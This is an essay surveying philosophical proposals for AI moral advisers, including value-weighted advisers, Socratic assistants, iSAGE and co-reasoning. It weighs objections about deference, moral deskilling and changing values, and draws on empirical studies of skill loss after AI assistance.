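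According to the passages Klincewicz reports, Savulescu and Maslen think their moral AI would enhance autonomy in two ways. It would prompt people to reflect on their values, since they must decide what they care about before they can assign any weights, and then help them act on the values they had endorsed.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) develop the idea in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* with the example of an empty cup. Someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle it but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up, so they guess, often wrongly by their own standards. People also misjudge cases when they have the facts, as when committed egalitarians are swayed by racial bias. Sometimes they judge correctly but are too tired or angry to act on it.

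Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would gather the facts and rank the options by the user's own principles. Users who couldn't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the system would work out rules from their answers. Or they could choose a ready-made version, such as one designed with help from Catholic experts. Giubilini and Savulescu modelled the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would judge the same way for everyone, but they have their adviser take its standards from the user because they want to respect people's autonomy as well as improve their decisions.

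They also expect the adviser to help people reach "reflective equilibrium", a state in which a person's general principles agree with their judgements about particular cases. Suppose a user tells the adviser that they want to do as much good as possible, and it recommends giving half their income to charity, which seems far too much to them. The user now sees a conflict between the principle they professed and what they are prepared to do. They might decide that they have been too selfish and give a third. They might instead weaken the principle, so that it requires them to help others only when the sacrifice is small, or conclude that they never believed in it.

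This is a good argument for advice that surprises people. Most advice doesn't, and a recommendation that sounds sensible gives its user no reason to re-examine anything. Even surprising advice helps only a user who argues with it, because someone who simply pays the half or deletes the message has not brought their principles and judgements any closer together.

### Advice without reasons

O'Neill and colleagues describe a woman called Flora who is wondering whether to give up meat. She visits her grandmother, who has lovingly cooked her a chicken. Suppose that, given everything Flora values, she ought to eat it, and her assistant tells her so. If she eats it only because of that advice, she may never have considered that refusing would hurt her grandmother or that accepting would show appreciation, and she is no better prepared to make a similar decision herself. On some philosophers' views,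 her act also has less moral worth, because acting morally requires some grasp of why the act is right.

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains the second complaint, which doesn't depend on any theory of moral worth, by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. A person can learn from an authority that stealing from a friend is wrong, but without understanding why, they will be poorly equipped for a case the authority never mentioned. The paper also cites an argument that people owe it to one another to use their own moral judgement, because communities find their moral mistakes collectively and someone who always defers leaves that work to others.

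O'Neill and colleagues accept that deferring to a friend on a moral question may be permissible when little is at stake or when the friend is better placed to judge. They doubt that the same holds for an AI system, which nobody can hold to account for bad advice.

A better reply is that the assistant could supply the reasons. It could remind Flora that she regretted refusing a similar meal last year and that her grandmother cooked this one for her. Flora could then see for herself why she should eat. O'Neill and colleagues agree that a user with adequate reasons would no longer depend on the advice itself, but in 2022 they doubted that such complex systems could explain themselves.

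Language models now give reasons fluently, although those reasons may not describe the computation that produced the advice. This may not matter much for Flora's purposes, because she can judge whether a point about her grandmother is a good one wherever it came from. Similarly, in an example from Landes and colleagues, a scientist whose colleague jokes that she has botched her statistics may check and find that she has. But Flora can't judge a consideration that the assistant left out.

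The objection also applies more to some advice than to other advice. Telling people which bin a cup belongs in doesn't make them worse moral thinkers, because it gives them a useful fact after they have already made the moral decision to recycle. Flora's assistant, however, is weighing her grandmother's feelings against an animal's life, and she needs to learn to do that herself.

### The prejudiced user

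Klincewicz objects that an adviser tied to the user's own values may improve nothing. He imagines John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese man and doesn't report it, because John grew up among racists and shares their views. John then gets such an adviser and meets the same situation again.

A prompt might help John if his bias were unconscious, but if he endorses it, he can accept everything the system tells him and still do nothing. If the system points out that the victim is Chinese, he takes that as a reason not to get involved, and if it adds that the officer is breaking the rules, he finds an excuse for the officer. Even if he has given fairness and benevolence the highest possible weights, so that the system advises him to report the abuse, he will tell himself that those values don't apply to people like the victim. The system has respected his autonomy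 but hasn't changed his bias.

Giubilini and Savulescu anticipate that some users will have bad values. They propose "moral filters", limits set by a panel of experts on which principles the adviser will accept, so that it would not, for example, advise anyone to kill or steal. The filters would block some bad values, but they would do little about John's prejudice, because the values he entered are admirable and the prejudice shows only when he decides whom they apply to.

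Klincewicz would instead build an adviser that argues. It would tell John that he ought to report the officer, then derive this from premises he finds hard to reject, using an established theory such as Kant's or utilitarianism. John could still refuse, and Klincewicz thinks he probably would, but he would have to notice that his racism conflicts with moral principles he claims to respect. Klincewicz answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that persuasion, unlike coercion, leaves the decision with John.

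His other hope is harder to reconcile with that answer. He notes that people sometimes trust machines more than they should, and suggests that a designer could exploit this to get John to listen. If John gives way because he overrates the machine, he is deferring again, and the same misplaced trust would lead him to follow an adviser with worse arguments. In the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice moved people's judgements towards whichever side it argued for.

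### Does moral struggle have value?

Even with better reasons, people might still lack something if the adviser removed all the difficulty. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, Frank (2019) imagines a "moral Shangri-La" in which doing right takes almost no effort. There, street lighting calms angry crowds, and a drug helps people feel for each of an earthquake's thousands of victims. When someone under stress starts a gossipy email, the computer releases a faint smell of apple pie and suggests a yoga break.

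People there would seldom struggle with temptation, doubt or guilt, and Frank describes what they might lose as a result. Guilt about cancelling on a friend can make someone think harder about friendship. Nurses who see wrongs they cannot prevent sometimes become whistleblowers. People who never struggle may come to believe that they and their society are already as good as they can be.

Frank nevertheless rejects the claim that moral progress needs struggle, mainly because attention is limited. If an electronic reminder prompts a doctor to greet patients warmly, the doctor has more energy for deciding whether a patient with mild dementia is competent to refuse life-saving treatment. Behaving well in one respect can also help people notice similar cases they had overlooked. Struggle can also harm people, since research links nurses' moral distress to burnout and to thoughts of leaving the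 profession.

Frank's argument openly assumes that the technology gets morality right, in order to isolate the question about struggle, but no assistant on sale does. When advice is wrong, a user's unease may be the only sign of it, so people who have stopped feeling uneasy are worse off than her citizens of Shangri-La. Her reply about attention also depends on what people do with the time they save. She leaves open whether struggle has value apart from any progress it brings.

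### Values that change

A profile of someone's values can go out of date. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and two colleagues criticise earlier designs, including Giubilini and Savulescu's own, for treating a person's morality as static. They argue that people partly form their values by making choices, so a list drawn up beforehand can't capture them. Users of the earlier advisers could change their settings at any time, but Lara expects few to bother, particularly if they believe a reliable computer has already endorsed their decisions. Landes and colleagues add that people may feel their moral work is finished once they have filled in the form listing their values.

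As a solution, Giubilini and colleagues propose iSAGE, a language model trained on what its user has written and done. It would tell a user who asked for advice that their past choices seem to put one value above another, and that someone with those priorities would probably choose a certain option. It would also state its reasons and how confident it was. A user who rejected the description would at least have to think about why it was wrong.

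This would keep the profile current, but the profile can also influence the person it describes. Giubilini and colleagues mention the danger of self-fulfilling prophecies. They also imagine an environmentalist who learns from iSAGE how far she falls short of her ideals and gives up on the cause.

A profile that follows every change has a different fault, which Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to return to her diet asks her assistant whether to eat the meat her host has cooked. It reminds her of that hope, and she replies that it doesn't reflect who she is. The profile may have been wrong from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may want the meat and be making excuses. An assistant that holds her to the old profile fails her if she has changed, but one that accepts whatever she says will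 help her rationalise every lapse.

Lang's hardest case comes from *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but he helps him anyway and feels guilty about it. An assistant that held Huck to his sincere convictions would have told him to turn Jim in.

### Loss of skill

These are arguments about what advice might do. Landes and colleagues fear "moral deskilling", in which people lose moral abilities they no longer exercise. They base this fear on an analogy with drivers who follow navigation apps and don't learn their way around, and they offer no measurements of moral skill. Researchers have measured what happens to other skills when AI does part of the work and then becomes unavailable.

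The clearest sign that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so this was not a failure to learn. But the study was not randomised, and differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop.

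In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths problems. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than a control group with only books and notes, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A second chatbot gave hints that teachers had helped to design and held back the answers. Its users scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam.

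In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. How they used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Participants who handed the work over tended to score below 40%, while those who asked for explanations tended to score 65% or more. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

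None of this evidence measures moral judgement, and the comparison is loose. Spotting a growth is a single perceptual task that a doctor repeats all day. Moral judgement draws on many abilities, and people exercise it with family and colleagues whether or not they have an assistant, so it may fade more slowly. But a person who was becoming less tactful or fair might not find out, because people aren't routinely tested on either, whereas a hospital can count missed growths.

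The results probably generalize best to everyday tasks that people hand over completely, such as planning a week or writing a difficult message. They also suggest that the danger is greatest for people who haven't yet learned the skill. A manager with twenty years' experience who lets an assistant draft her criticism of an employee can check the draft against what she has learned, but a new manager who does this from the first day may never gain the experience to do so.

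### Advisers that leave the thinking to the user

The maths chatbot that withheld answers did no measurable harm to learning. Several philosophers have proposed moral advisers that work in a similar way, though the proposals differ in what the user has to do.

Lara and Jan Deckers devised a Socratic assistant that questions the user's tentative answer to a moral problem. It has no list of values. It might ask what the user means by "fair", point out a false factual claim or two conflicting statements, and encourage the user to imagine how someone else sees the matter. It could ask John what difference between two victims makes fairness apply to only one of them. The user always decides, and is meant to learn to ask such questions unaided.

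Landes and colleagues think this is the most promising design, and they explain why with an example about the weather. Someone who is told that it is raining depends on the speaker, but someone who is pointed to the window can see the rain for themselves. They call advisers that tell "authority machines" and advisers that point "inspiration machines". The difference depends on whether the user treats the output as something to think about, which requires an adviser that seems worth listening to but not worth obeying. Phrasing advice as a question isn't enough, since "Are you *sure* you want to order steak?" is a question in form only.

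Lang's proposal, "co-reasoning", keeps the personal profile but lets both the user and the model challenge it. The model represents the user as they are and as they hope to become. When the two conflict, or when the user disowns an old value, the model prompts them to explain why. If a user says that giving to charity is too demanding, it might prompt them to consider whether other commitments once felt too demanding and what is different now. A sudden, convenient change requires more explanation than a small one, and the user can demand reasons from the model in return.

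| Design | What the user must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic assistant | Propose an answer, defend it and revise it | Tiring, and sometimes unpleasant |
| Inspiration machine | Treat advice as material for thought | Users may obey it anyway |
| Co-reasoning | Share a detailed profile and explain changes of mind | People can't always explain a real change |

Lara admits that his assistant would suit only people who at least partly share Socrates' belief that the unexamined life is not worth living. That is a serious limit, because those people are probably the least likely to stop thinking for themselves. Lang also doubts that any questioner can be neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks.

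Lang's own design has trouble with a case like Huck's, because Huck had changed but could not have said how. The model would neither forbid nor force a choice, but it might not update its profile until the user gave a good enough reason. Users should be able to overrule it there too. Otherwise, people who can't justify a change well enough will keep being reminded of values they have outgrown.

### Can such an adviser speak first?

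All three designs suit a conversation that the user starts. Socratic questioning takes time and patience, and a person who opens the conversation presumably has some of both. The same questions are a nuisance to someone ordering from a waiter. An unsolicited question also tends to sound like a judgement. If an assistant speaks up when its user orders steak but not when they order quinoa, the user will know what it recommends, however open-ended its wording is. Co-reasoning needs users to give a considered account of themselves, which people rarely do in reply to an alert. Lang also counts frequency of use among the risks. He contrasts someone who rarely consults such a model with someone who consults it constantly and trusts its description of them as readily as their own memory.

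But an adviser that speaks only when asked can't help with problems its user hasn't noticed. Giubilini and colleagues give the example of Alex, who values her family and visits her parents every holiday until she starts a new job that fills her time with travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE could point out that the gaps between visits were growing and suggest video calls before her next trips. It could add that she seems to have put career above family over the past year, and leave her to consider whether she meant to.

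This is proactive assistance, and it could still leave the judgement to Alex. It would do so better without the suggestion about video calls, which assumes that she wants to close the gap. She may have decided that these two years are for work. The system could instead show her the dates of her visits and ask whether she is content with them. That would tell her what she had missed and let her draw her own conclusion.

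Timing would matter as much as wording. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish help given before a decision from help given on the spot. Most on-the-spot prompts reach people when they are busy. But if the calendar shows that Flora is visiting her grandmother on Sunday, an assistant could ask her on Friday what she will do if there is chicken. She would have two days to think or to ring her grandmother, and the assistant could say nothing at lunch. One such question a fortnight would be easier to take seriously than several a day, given how quickly people in the HeartSteps trial stopped responding to suggestions to walk.

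A proactive version would keep some of the drawbacks of constant monitoring. It would have to read Alex's messages to learn about her parents, and it would influence which parts of her life she examined by raising her parents rather than a neglected friend. It would also need to prompt her less often as she got better at noticing such things herself. A teacher might sensibly aim for that, but a company that charges by the month has little reason to design a product its customers will stop needing.
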